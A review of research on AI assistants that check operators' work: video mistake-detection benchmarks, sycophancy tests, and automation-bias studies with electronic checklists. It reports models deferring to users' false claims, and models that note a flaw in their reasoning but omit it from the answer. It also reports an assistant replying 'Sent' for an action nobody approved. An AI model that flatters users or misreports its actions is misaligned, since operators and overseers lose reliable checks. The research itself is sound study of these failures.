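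The protocol also left out what happens after an error, although 73% of the 707 mistakes in the full set of toy-assembly annotations follow an earlier one in the same recording. Of the 47 people in the toy test, 35 also appeared in the training videos, so the test gave little evidence of how a detector would perform with a new operator.

Other high scores on these truncated videos require similar caution. The 2025 survey by Li and colleagues lists recall between 93% and 100% for TI-PREGO, a successor to PREGO, but gives no precision figures. A system can reach high recall by flagging nearly everything. One version of PREGO in the same table found 93.3% of the tent mistakes, but fewer than one in ten of its alarms were right.

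### General-purpose models as coaches

A plant might prefer a general vision-language model, which takes images and text, over a detector that needs recordings of each job. Such a model can read the written procedure and explain what is wrong. *GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these models speak at the right time. Its benchmark has 2,458 videos of cooking, fitness and other manual tasks, drawn partly from CaptainCook4D and HoloAssist.

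At each test moment, the model received the last 60 seconds of video and the earlier dialogue. It then had to stay silent, give the next instruction, confirm a finished step or correct an error. About half the moments called for a remark and the rest called for silence. Liu and colleagues reported each outcome as a share of all test moments. Dividing by the moments of each kind gives the two error rates more directly:

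| Model | Silent when a remark was due | Spoke when silence was right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67% | 18% |
| MMDuet2 | almost 100% | under 1% |

The 22% missed-intervention rate that the paper's conclusion gives for Gemini 3 Pro is a share of all moments, including those when the model should have been silent. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the fewest remarks of the models in this table, but it also spoke most often when it shouldn't have. Making a model larger didn't reliably help. Training one on the benchmark's own videos made it speak less often, with fewer false alarms but more missed remarks.

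These figures understate how often the models miss a mistake, because they count only silence, not unhelpful remarks made at the right moment. In one example, a person making a pizza in a mug reaches for the sauce and needs a reminder to use marinara, not salsa. Doubao-Seed-1.8, a ByteDance model, congratulated them on grabbing the pizza sauce and told them to add it. In a joint check, this is worse than silence because it gives the operator a confirmation to rely on. Gemini 3 Pro scored 33 out of 100 for routine instructions and 20 for pointing out errors on a measure that also rates the content of the remarks.

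The test was easier than real use in one important way, since by default the dialogue history contained the correct earlier remarks instead of the model's own. When Liu and colleagues used the model's own remarks on a sample of 100 videos, Doubao's missed remarks rose from 6% to 51% of all test moments.

They also queried the models every second on those 100 videos, which is closer to continuous monitoring. Gemini 3 Pro responded when it should have stayed silent at 48% of the moments. That rate would produce more than 1,700 unwanted responses an hour, although a practical system would presumably merge some of them. Doubao scored 90 out of 100 overall because it mostly stayed silent, which was nearly always correct. But it also stayed silent at about three quarters of the moments that called for a remark, so the overall score would be a poor guide to choosing an assistant.

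### Questions about a single step

Part of the task is speaking at the right moment, so a model might do better if someone pointed it to the step in question. In *EgoErrorVQA*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,857 short clips from four sets of recordings. For each clip, the model received the written procedure, the name of the action and definitions of eight types of error. It had to decide whether the step was correct and, if not, name the type of error.

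People who answered the same questions were right 85.9% of the time, with a precision of 82.6%, compared with 57.9% and 17.5% for GPT-4o. An alarm that names the wrong type of error counts against precision, which makes the gap in precision look larger than it would if only detection were scored. But GPT-4o's published rates imply that it accepted roughly half of the faulty steps as correct.

The other models tended either to flag most steps as errors or to accept most steps as correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, flagged almost every error but accepted only about 6% of the correct steps. EgoGPT, a model specialised in first-person video, accepted 94% of the correct steps and caught hardly any errors. It had the highest accuracy of any model, 66.4%, but answering "correct" for every clip would have scored 70.5%.

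Skipped steps were especially hard to detect. GPT-4o identified 27% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 9%, and most of the small open models none. A clip can show that someone has picked up a wrench when the procedure specifies a screwdriver, but detecting a missing step requires working out what should have happened and ruling out that it happened earlier, outside the clip.

Small models can fail even at judging whether a step is finished. In *From Instructions to Assistance*, Toschi, Brunello and colleagues (2026) matched online videos of people assembling IKEA furniture with pages from the manuals. They showed eight open models a page and some frames from either the start or the end of the step, and asked whether the person had completed it. Accuracy ranged from 49.7% to 56.8%, while guessing would give about 50%.

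The results from these eight models are weak evidence about today's best systems, because the models had only 3 to 12 billion parameters, dated from about 2024, and ran on a single consumer graphics card. Toschi and colleagues chose small models partly because a factory may not want to send video of its work to an outside company. Such a factory would have better open models to choose from now, but it should test them on this question before relying on them to mark steps as complete.

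The closed models are also old. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025. The most recent closed models in *GuideMe* are GPT-5.2, from late 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026. No frontier model from late 2026 was tested in these papers, and no other results for such models on these benchmarks were found. Newer models may well do better, so the scores don't establish a limit on what assistants can do.

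### Training on mistakes

The best results come from a model trained on examples of mistakes. In *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video*, Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror (2026) used EgoPER, a set of 389 videos of people preparing five simple recipes, such as coffee and oatmeal. EgoPER's standard training videos contain no mistakes, so they moved most of the videos with mistakes into the training set and kept 58 videos for testing, 25 of which contain mistakes.

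Their assistant uses Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. It receives the written recipe and looks at five seconds of video at a time. If no action has finished, it adds another five seconds. When an action finishes, it reports which instruction the person was attempting, when the attempt began and ended, and whether the attempt was correct.

Feldman and colleagues compared two versions, one with separate components for identifying the step, locating it in time and judging it, and one that did all three at once. The joint version reached an F1 of 84.1 and the version with separate components reached 80.7. When an early component chose the wrong step, the later ones were more likely to fail. The same could happen in an assistant for the pump. If one module identifies the wrong valve, a later module that checks the lock is little use.

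The main F1 score weights correct steps and errors equally. The joint version had an F1 of 63.7 when averaged over the four kinds of error. It found 28 of 33 modified steps, such as stirring with a knife instead of a spoon, and 11 of 19 slips, which defeat the purpose of a step and need repair. With so few examples, one or two different answers would change these rates noticeably.

Without the extra training, the same model had an accuracy of 88.7% but an F1 of 8.9. Since about 89% of the test steps were correct, a model could reach that accuracy without finding any errors. Its other results suggest that it also failed to follow the procedure. It listed every step that people had skipped, but only because it also listed so many that they hadn't.

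The trained joint version found almost 98% of the skipped steps with few false reports, but it identified them by comparing the recipe with all the actions it had seen by the end of the video. A step that is missing halfway through may still come later, so any earlier warning is provisional. For the pump, a final report that nobody fitted the lock would arrive after the technician had opened the pump. The assistant needs a rule that the lock must be on before the first bolt is loosened, so that it can check at that point.

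The training and test videos cover the same five recipes, and Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other work. Still, the difference between the trained and untrained versions suggests that a site could gain a lot by collecting examples of its own mistakes, though it would need enough of them, including the rare ones that matter most. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection*, Ozsoy, Doorenbos and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for such examples by prompting an existing model with the recipe and the video. But their method needs the complete recording, so it is better suited to reviewing a job afterward than to giving warnings during it.

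### Industrial tasks

*IndEgo* (2025) is closer to plant work than kitchen datasets are. It contains 197 hours of first-person video from an industrial research facility in Germany, where twenty participants assembled, inspected, repaired and moved equipment, alone or in pairs. Its mistake test uses 1,166 sequences across 25 tasks, with both planned and unplanned errors, including skipped steps, mishandled tools and breaches of safety rules.

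The best model without extra training was Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an experimental Google model from around the end of 2024. It had a recall of 48.2%, a precision of 35.6% and an F1 of 40.9, so it missed about half the mistakes and nearly two in three of its alarms were wrong. The prompts also helped it considerably. Some asked directly about a known mistake, such as whether the worker had left a trolley in the corridor. An assistant that has to notice an unexpected error would probably do worse.

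In one additional experiment, the researchers marked on the video where the worker was looking and told the model to concentrate there. This raised F1 only from .38 to .39 on average. It helped when the worker did something wrong in plain view, but could make detection slightly worse when the mistake was elsewhere, such as an object the worker forgot to pack. An assistant that follows the operator's gaze is more likely to overlook what the operator overlooks. Adding a fixed camera's view to the worker's own also raised F1 only slightly, from .43 to .44.

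### Recorded operators cannot react

In all these tests, the assistant works on a recording, so no operator is present to rely on it. *GuideMe* describes its task as a closed loop of instruction, observation and correction, but the person in the video does the same thing next whatever the model outputs. Feldman and colleagues say that their replayed videos can't capture live interaction, the usefulness of alerts or recovery from errors. The tests also can't show whether an operator would dismiss a correct alarm, or stop checking because the assistant had been silent for twenty minutes. Finding out whether the assistant would accept a false "valve closed" from the operator would require a different kind of test.

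The published rates show that a small drop in a person's care can cancel the benefit of a weak assistant. Suppose the technician misses 5% of errors alone, and an assistant with PROVIA's cooking recall at the strict budget fails independently of her. The assistant would miss about 85% of the errors she misses, so undetected errors would fall from 5% to 4.2%. But if having the assistant makes her slightly less careful and her own miss rate rises above 5.9%, the pair will miss more errors than she did alone.

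At the loosest budget, which allows sixty false alarms an hour, the conditional miss rate would be 16%, and her miss rate could rise to about 31% before the benefit disappeared. But this assumes that she acts on every correct alarm, and people who get that many false ones may well start to ignore alarms.

Both calculations also assume independence, because the benchmarks don't measure the conditional miss rate. HoloAssist and the toy-assembly videos could help fill this gap because they include annotations of corrections, and a person who corrects a mistake has noticed it. Researchers could compare an assistant's recall on corrected and uncorrected mistakes, but the papers instead break their results down by type of error, severity or position in the job. The comparison would have to exclude deliberate errors, since the person already knows about them.

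## Tests of how assistants respond to a user's false report

A chat assistant with no camera or sensor has only the operator's word that a step is done. Suppose the technician closes pump B's valve by mistake and types "valve closed". The assistant accepts her report and replies that she can fit the lock. A language model writes each reply from the whole conversation so far, so later answers build on that report. By the time she asks about loosening the bolts, the conversation contains her claim, the assistant's confirmation and an instruction that makes sense only if the right valve is shut, but no reading from the valve itself.

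Sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with its user too readily, can make the model less likely to challenge a false report. The relevant kind here is factual sycophancy, which Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) define in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* as a shift from the answer a model would otherwise give toward a user's mistaken, unsupported belief. By this definition, the assistant's reply to "valve closed" isn't sycophantic, because it would not otherwise have given a different answer. It would be sycophantic if she had also mentioned that pump A's gauge read four bar and the assistant still told her to go ahead. More evidence would help an assistant that lacks information, but not one that ignores the evidence it has. Most published tests examine the second problem.

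### Flaws that models leave unmentioned

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMPCBench*, gave 14 models 3,146 questions that had no valid answer as posed. They made them by damaging exam-style questions, most of them with images, in nine subjects from mathematics to medicine. The flaws were of four kinds:

- Unclear expression: the wording is ambiguous, or the user's aim is unclear.
- Contradiction: the text conflicts with the image, two images conflict, or the text conflicts with itself.
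- Missing premise: the image is absent, damaged or irrelevant, or the question itself is absent.
- Beyond capability: nobody could work out the answer from the material, for instance because it lies in an unknowable future.

The prompt gave no hint of a flaw. A model got credit only if it explicitly said something was wrong, so working around the problem without mentioning it counted as a miss.

On average, the models pointed out 33.2% of the flaws. GPT-5.2 pointed out 28%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 40%, and the best model, Qwen3-VL-235B, 60%. The models did much better on unanswerable questions, at 71%. Text that contradicts its image is the closest match to a technician who reports a closed valve but attaches a photo of an open one. The models pointed out an average of 31% of these contradictions, ranging from about 10% (GPT-5-mini) to 70% (Gemini 3 Pro).

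Some models found the flaw but left it out of their answer. For five of the models, the researchers could also score the reasoning text generated before the answer. The reasoning mentioned the flaw in 47% of cases, but the answer did so in only 28%. On average, 46% of the flaws mentioned in the reasoning were missing from the answer, ranging from 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 68% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision. Li and colleagues conclude that the models put compliance ahead of scrutiny. That is plausible, but the counts can't rule out that a model raised the problem and then decided, perhaps wrongly, that it wasn't one.

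Models that object more often also object to more sound questions. In a comparison of 639 flawed questions with their undamaged originals, Qwen3-VL-235B caught 59% of the flaws and objected to 19% of the originals, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 40% and objected to 1.6%. Half of the questions were flawed, a far higher share than plant operators would expect among their reports. If one report in a hundred were false and the same rates applied, about one in 33 of Qwen's objections would be justified, and about one in five of Claude's. The comparison used exam questions, and the newest model tested dates from late 2025.

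### A patient who has already made the diagnosis

A user's mistaken belief can also shape a whole conversation. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) simulated this with 1,273 multiple-choice cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o-mini played the patient and, in the standard version, described the case fully. In the biased version, it stuck to a wrong diagnosis and stressed the facts that supported it, but still reported the facts that contradicted it. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested chose one of four answers.

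All six models did worse with the biased patient. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 64% to 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Between 47% and 81% of the wrong answers matched the patient's diagnosis. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the one third expected if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options. They chose the most misleading wrong option as the patient's belief, so that baseline is probably too low, and the fall in accuracy is better evidence of the patient's influence.

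Changing the prompt helped only a little. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy for all six, by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Telling them to look out for the patient's bias raised accuracy for four models and lowered it for two. Telling them to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions lowered accuracy for four of the six.

Handing the finished conversation to a second model, o1-mini, worked better. Accuracy with the biased patient rose by 10 to 39 points for five models and fell by one point for GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from o1-mini being better at diagnosis, since accuracy with the unbiased patient rose too. But o1-mini was still limited by working from another model's conversation. It was right 64% to 76% of the time that way, compared with 85% when it questioned the biased patient itself. Someone who reviews a job only from the chat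 log has the same limitation, because the log doesn't contain answers to questions that nobody asked.

The simulated patient was an extreme case who never wavered, and none of the six models is newer than 2024.

### How current models weigh a user's word

Newer models still defer to users, but some do so much more than others. Shapira and colleagues gave four of them, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer. Half the suggestions were wrong answers to questions the model had got right, and half were right answers to questions it had got wrong. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Opus 5 21%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time and Opus 5 27%.

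Prompts that warned a model against sycophancy had a similar side effect, making it less willing to accept suggestions from trustworthy sources as well as from the user. In a joint check, the operator is also supposed to correct the assistant, and an assistant told to doubt the technician may be slower to accept that it has the wrong valve number.

The models don't seem to defer just to please the user, since telling them that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference. Shapira and colleagues argue that models treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. They also found that a wrong answer from a lookup tool was particularly persuasive, and that most models moved nearly as far when the user merely reported that the tool had returned it. If a technician types "the gauge reads zero", an assistant may therefore treat the message almost like a reading from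 the gauge itself.

Models may be easier to mislead when they start out unsure. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), 56% of Qwen's initially uncertain answers and 40% of Doubao's changed to match the user's mistaken belief when the models' reasoning mode was on.

Assistants do better when they can look something up. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete a folder and says it is empty, but the folder's record shows one item. Across 16 such tasks, 27 older agents went ahead in 28% of runs on average, compared with 67% when the request left out the false claim. The claim seems to have given them something to check. The newest Claude and GPT models never acted on a false claim of this sort.

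Falsely denying that a competing record existed had the opposite effect. When two flight reservations matched the customer's name and the user insisted there was only one, 18 older agents went ahead in 78% of runs, up from 65% without the claim, even though the search result showed a count of two. A technician between two identical pumps might well make a similar claim by typing "There's only one valve here", whereas "Valve A is closed" is more like the claim about the folder.

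Zhao and colleagues also prove that if everything an agent can look up is the same whether a claim is true or false, the agent will act equally often in both cases until it asks a question. A stricter prompt changes both rates by the same amount. If the technician would type "valve closed" whether or not the valve was closed, a stricter prompt can make the assistant challenge more reports, but not challenge false reports at a higher rate than true ones.

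Telephone support is closer to the pump case because the user does part of the work. Barres and Dong (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, found that agents did significantly worse when they had to guide a simulated telecom customer than when they worked alone. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, made such customers harder to deal with while keeping the tasks solvable, and the scores of seven agents fell by 13 to 39.5 points. The drop includes all kinds of failures, so it doesn't show how often the agents accepted a false report.

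### Four replies to "valve closed"

The technician at pump B has just shut the wrong valve. When she types "valve closed", the assistant can accept her report by replying, "Good. Now fit the lock." This reply takes no time and adds no information, and she locks the wrong valve.

If the assistant asks an operator at the wrong valve "Are you sure?", she sees that the valve in front of her is shut and answers "yes". The question would help if she had tapped the checkbox too early or already had doubts, but it doesn't help when she is honestly mistaken, because she would give the same answer at the right valve. After twenty such questions, she will probably answer without looking.

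A better question is "What code is on the valve's tag?", as long as the operator's copy of the procedure doesn't show the code. She reads out the code for pump B, and the assistant, which has the list of codes, tells her to stop. The question has to be open because she may answer yes to "Is the pressure zero?" simply from knowing what the answer ought to be. The tag shows only which valve she is at, and she could read it without touching the wheel. A code that is visible only when the handle is in the closed position would also show that she had shut that valve. Her answer is still a self-report, so she could misread the code or make it up.

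The assistant can also reply, "Recorded as reported, not verified. Fit the lock next." This keeps the missing verification visible until a later check, such as a pressure reading on pump A before the first bolt, though it adds no information about the valve. The label should have its own field in the job record, because an assistant may lose track of what was verified and what was only reported in a long conversation. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a case in which an assistant suggested sending market reports to clients without further approval. The user never agreed and asked about a basketball game instead, but GPT replied "Sent" to a later message.

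The table compares the four replies using invented figures. One report in a hundred is false, and true reports always pass.

| Reply | Time per report | False reports caught | Accepted reports that are false | Time per false report caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | none | none | 1% | – |
| "Are you sure?" | 5 seconds | 10% | 0.9% | 83 minutes |
| Ask for a reading | 30 seconds | 90% | 0.1% | 56 minutes |
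| Record as unverified | almost none | none until a later check | 1% until then | depends on the later check |

In this example, asking for a reading takes six times as long as "Are you sure?" but costs less for each error it catches.

An assistant that finds a problem should state it bluntly. In an experiment with 300 people, *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compared ways of correcting a false statement. English and German speakers reliably became more doubtful only when the model's answer rejected the statement outright. Chinese speakers' views changed reliably only when the answer first affirmed the statement and then hedged. Even after an outright rejection, English and German speakers rated the statement inaccurate less than half the time. The models' answers to such requests averaged about 47 lines, only two or three of which contained the correction, so readers may have missed it. A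 short correction such as "Stop. That is pump B's valve" would be harder to miss.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI, in its Model Spec, and Anthropic, in its 2026 constitution for the Claude models, both tell their models to point out apparent mistakes but leave the final decision to the user. OpenAI also tells its models not to be sycophantic, to express uncertainty when it would affect what the user does, and to take more care when a wrong answer could cause serious harm. Anthropic asks Claude for confidence that matches the evidence and for honest opinions, even unwelcome ones, and warns against needless caveats and lecturing.

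These are aims, not measurements of what the models do. They also apply better to choices the technician and her employer can make, such as whether to replace the seal today, than to facts they can't decide, such as whether the valve is shut. Zhao and colleagues' standard for agents permits an action once the agent has seen that each underlying claim is true, the user has confirmed it, or the agent has disclosed the doubt while the action can still be undone. This standard has the same limitation because it accepts the user's confirmation, which may be enough for deleting her own folder but doesn't change the pressure in a pump.

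### When a challenge is worth the time

A technician with twenty years' experience won't put up for long with an assistant that questions every report. Nearly all her reports are true, so nearly all the questions waste her time and distract her from the work. If she learns to answer them by habit, she will do the same when a report is false. She may also stop using the assistant, in which case it can't catch any of her errors.

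These are good reasons to ask fewer questions, but not to stop asking. In the invented example, asking for a reading takes 56 minutes of work per error caught. That is too much if an error means mopping up cold water, but worthwhile if it means a spray of hot liquid. The assistant could accept reports about steps that are easy to undo, mark them as unverified, and ask for a reading just before the first bolt is loosened. It could ask earlier when errors are more likely, such as when valves look alike.

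Someone still has to decide which steps are high-stakes. If the assistant infers this from the conversation, it can adopt the operator's error in that decision too. A technician who wrongly believes the line carries cold water will tell the assistant so, and it will ask her fewer questions. The site can avoid this by marking the high-stakes steps in the written procedure.

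## Simulator experiments with electronic checklists and computerised procedures

Simulator studies, unlike the video benchmarks and the chat tests, include a real operator who can come to rely on the assistant. Since about 1990, researchers have given pilots and students automated aids that check their work or tell them what to do, and watched what happened when something went wrong. These aids are far simpler than a language model. Most compare switch positions or gauge readings with a list. But their users faced the same choice as the pump technician, who can look at the gauge herself or leave it to the assistant.

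A correct aid generally helped. When the aid was wrong or silent, people often did worse than people who had no aid at all.

### How an electronic checklist works

With a paper checklist, pilots have to keep track of their own place. *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists* (Myers, 2016) lists four errors that NASA researchers wanted to reduce: losing track of the current item, skipping an item after an interruption, putting an item off and forgetting to return to it, and saying an item is done when it isn't.

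Boorman explained in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (2001) how the electronic checklist on the Boeing 777, which entered service in the 1990s, deals with all four. A box on the screen marks the current item and moves to the next incomplete one. If the crew breaks off to handle something more urgent, the checklist keeps their place. The message "checklist complete" appears only when every item is done. When the aircraft detects a fault, it queues the right emergency checklist for the crew.

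The fourth error, a false "done", is the hardest to prevent, and the checklist relies on sensed items, also called closed-loop items, to prevent it. The aircraft reads the position of a switch or lever, and the line turns green only if the position is right. The aircraft can't sense open-loop items, such as telling the cabin crew to prepare for landing, so the pilot ticks them by hand and the tick is a self-report.

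Some steps must wait until later in the flight. After a hydraulic failure, for instance, the crew may have to set the flaps differently for landing, perhaps an hour later. The 777 checklist attaches these deferred items to the approach or landing checklist, so the crew sees them when they are due. An assistant at the pump could defer an unverified "valve closed" item in the same way.

The 777's electronic checklist doesn't warn the crew if they never open any of the checklists due before take-off. It shows the missed checklist only when they next use the system. Some electronic checklists aren't connected to the aircraft and respond only to what the crew enters. Nicholls and Leathley (2000), in *Development of Guidance on the Design, Presentation and Use of Electronic Checklists*, call these stand-alone systems. A stand-alone checklist on a tablet can keep the pilot's place, but it has no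 more evidence about the flaps than a chat assistant has about the valve.

### Three checklists in one simulator

In the winter of 1990, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani of NASA's Ames Research Center tested how much of the checklist work the computer should do. Twelve two-person crews from one large US airline flew the same four short trips in a simulator of an advanced airliner. Four crews used a paper checklist, four used an electronic one that they had to acknowledge by hand, and four used an electronic one that marked items complete automatically. *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994) describes the designs in detail.

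With the hand-acknowledged version, the pilot touched each line on the screen before the computer checked the aircraft, and so committed to an answer before seeing the computer's. If the pilot touched "Flaps 25°" and the flaps were at 25°, the checklist moved on; otherwise, the line turned amber.

In the automatic version, the computer checked first. As soon as a pilot called up the checklist, it scanned every item and showed the completed ones in green. It could sense about 70% of the items, and the pilot had to deal only with the rest and any that were incomplete. A careful pilot might still glance at the flap lever, but the procedure didn't require it.

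Both designs were meant to add a second check to the pilot's own. The automatic checklist does this only if the pilot keeps checking too. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, reported evidence for this "potential down-side" of a checklist that fully duplicates the crew's monitoring. The hand-acknowledged checklist doesn't remove the problem, because a pilot who trusts the computer to catch mistakes can touch every line without looking at anything else.

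Other results favoured the automatic checklist. Crews using it finished the checklist after engine start significantly faster than either of the other groups. An experienced pilot who sat in the cockpit and scored every crew from 1 to 5 also gave them the highest marks:

| Average score | Paper | Acknowledged by hand | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication and decisions | 3.88 | 3.83 | 4.3 |
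| Managing workload | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.75 |
| Checklists, procedures and handling | 3.7 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

Each average comes from only four crews, and the observer could see which checklist they were using.

Segal studied how checklist design affected the two pilots' checks on each other. Pilots learn a lot by watching each other's hands. In one incident report he cites, a captain couldn't see the radio frequency because the first officer's hand was in the way, so he lifted the hand and found that the frequency was wrong. Segal expected the automatic checklist to give the other pilot fewer movements to watch than the hand-acknowledged one, because it completes itself, but he found no significant difference. Crews with the paper checklist showed less activity than those with the hand-acknowledged version, though this was partly because Segal counted mostly actions directed at the checklist screen.

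### The wrong engine

On the last trip, the simulated aircraft hit birds just after take-off from San Francisco. An engine-fire warning came on for nine seconds. Both engines lost power, but the right one was much worse, with very little thrust and low instrument readings. The crew had to work out what had happened, decide what to do about the engines and return to land.

All twelve crews landed safely, but six shut down the left engine, the healthier of the two. One of the four crews with paper checklists made this error, compared with five of the eight with electronic ones. Segal takes these counts from an analysis by Kathleen Mosier, who also found that the crews who left both engines running had discussed more information about the aircraft's state.

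In *Electronic Checklists*, their paper on the engine shutdown, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) suggest that some checklists encourage crews to rely on what the checklist shows about the system's state instead of looking at the system itself. Such crews gather less information. The researchers also compared crews who worked from the checklist with crews who worked from memory, and concluded that working from memory can have the same effect. In both cases the crew can complete the procedure without examining much of the aircraft.

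Twelve crews are too few to establish this. If the type of checklist made no difference and six of the crews would have shut down the left engine anyway, the paper group would still have included one or none of those six 27% of the time. The published counts also combine the two electronic designs, so they don't show whether the automatic one was worse. Discussion may have helped crews make the right decision, but crews that were already unsure which engine had failed would also have had more to discuss.

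Segal points out that the observer's scores conflict with Mosier's counts. The observer thought the automatic group communicated and decided best, while the electronic groups combined made the shutdown error more often. A crew that works quickly and smoothly may look competent while checking less. But with four crews in each group, either result could be due to chance.

### An aid that was right 88 times in 100

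Researchers could run larger experiments once they replaced airline crews with students and the full simulator with a desktop version. Skitka describes two of these experiments in *Automation*, a report to NASA on work done with Mosier. In the first, 80 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the matching button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map.

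Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. In 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right.

The group averages show where the aid helped and where it did harm. In the unaided column, the figure for wrong instructions can be calculated from the other averages and the total.

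| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| 6 where the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| 6 where the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 | −3.9 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

When the aid stayed silent, students who had it missed 41% of the events (omission errors), while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The unaided rate is so low partly because any button press counted as noticing, even a wrong one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, the aided students followed it 65% of the time (commission errors), although a gauge or map they knew to be accurate showed it was wrong. Nearly a quarter of them made all six possible commission errors, and only one made none.

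Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, because it was right so often. A correct prompt increased correct responses by about 0.13 per event, and a failure reduced them by about 0.52 on average. As a rough estimate, if people behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would do more harm than good once it failed on more than about one event in five. In practice, people would probably trust a worse aid less, which would reduce both the benefit of its correct prompts and the harm from its failures.

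This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If the six silent events are the ones that could kill someone, a five-point improvement in the total is not reassuring. Similarly, the pump assistant may remind the technician about dozens of tags and labels she would have forgotten, but still leave her less protected against a leaking valve.

The students over-relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and their estimates of how often its instructions were correct were too low by a similar amount. Students who made more errors were more likely to agree that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map (the correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors). They answered this question after the session, however, so some may have been explaining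 their behaviour in hindsight.

The students with the aid also tracked the moving target no better than those without it, and they found the session just as difficult, although designers often justify automation by saying that it frees attention for other work.

### Adding a second person

Airliners normally have two pilots, and one might catch what the other misses. Skitka's next experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student operated the joystick and buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

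On average, students missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. The pairs did no better than the individuals on either measure.

An average of 1.85 missed events out of six is a miss rate of 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss about 10% of the events, or 0.6 out of six. A drop from 1.85 to 0.6 would very probably have shown up with this many crews. The second student therefore added much less protection than an independent checker would have.

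Several of the routes to a joint miss could explain this. Both students watched the same screen and the aid alerted neither of them, so they had no cue to look. Each may have left the watching to the other, as people in groups often do. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes when they shared the job as when they worked alone. The multiplication problems may also have kept the second student too busy to help. The student experiment can't separate these explanations, and strangers meeting a course requirement don't represent a trained crew well.

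A related study at NASA Ames used professional pilots in two-person crews. The crews made the same kinds of error, but the study had no pilots working alone, so it couldn't show whether the second pilot helped.

### Warnings and training

The same experiment tested two remedies, one of which was to show half the crews the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. It made no difference to either kind of error. The word is easy to ignore when it appears every time, as is an assistant's "Are you sure?" at every step.

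The crews also received one of three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the aid against the gauges, and a second learned that they had to. A third group learned that they had to check, and also learned what omission and commission errors are and how people come to make them.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 |
| "You must check" | 3.31 |
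| "You must check", with the errors explained | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a reliable difference. Crews who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and it did not reduce omission errors. This is plausible, because a wrong instruction gives a trained operator something to check at a particular moment. When the aid misses something, the operator has no such cue and has to keep watching the gauges as if the aid weren't there, which is just as tiring for someone who knows about the problem.

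For the pump, this suggests that a site can train technicians to question an assistant that reports "pressure zero", but shouldn't expect training to help much when the assistant doesn't mention a leak. Requiring the technician to read the gauge at a fixed point in the procedure would give her a definite task even then.

Seeing an aid fail may do more than a warning to make operators check it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews earlier experiments in which people supervised a simulated life-support system with the help of an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, between 21% and 75% of them followed it. Those who had never seen the aid fail during training were more likely to rely on it without checking. In the paper's own second experiment, a failure changed people's behaviour more than a period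 of reliable operation did. A plant could therefore build deliberate mistakes by the assistant into training, where they do no harm.

### People who check and still miss it

The life-support simulator hides each reading until the operator clicks on it, then shows it for ten seconds. Researchers can therefore see whether the operator looked at the two to four readings needed to confirm a typical diagnosis.

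In the earlier experiments, most people who followed a wrong diagnosis hadn't opened all of those readings. Few of those who had opened them made the error. On this evidence, the main problem is that people stop before checking all the readings, and the remedy is to get them to check the rest.

Manzey and colleagues found two further kinds of error. Some people saw that the readings contradicted the aid and sided with the aid anyway. Others opened the right readings without taking them in, which the researchers compare to "looking-but-not-seeing". A record that the operator opened the gauge display therefore doesn't prove that she checked it, and neither would a helmet camera that follows the technician's eyes to the gauge. Asking her to state the number would be a better check, like asking for the code on the valve's tag.

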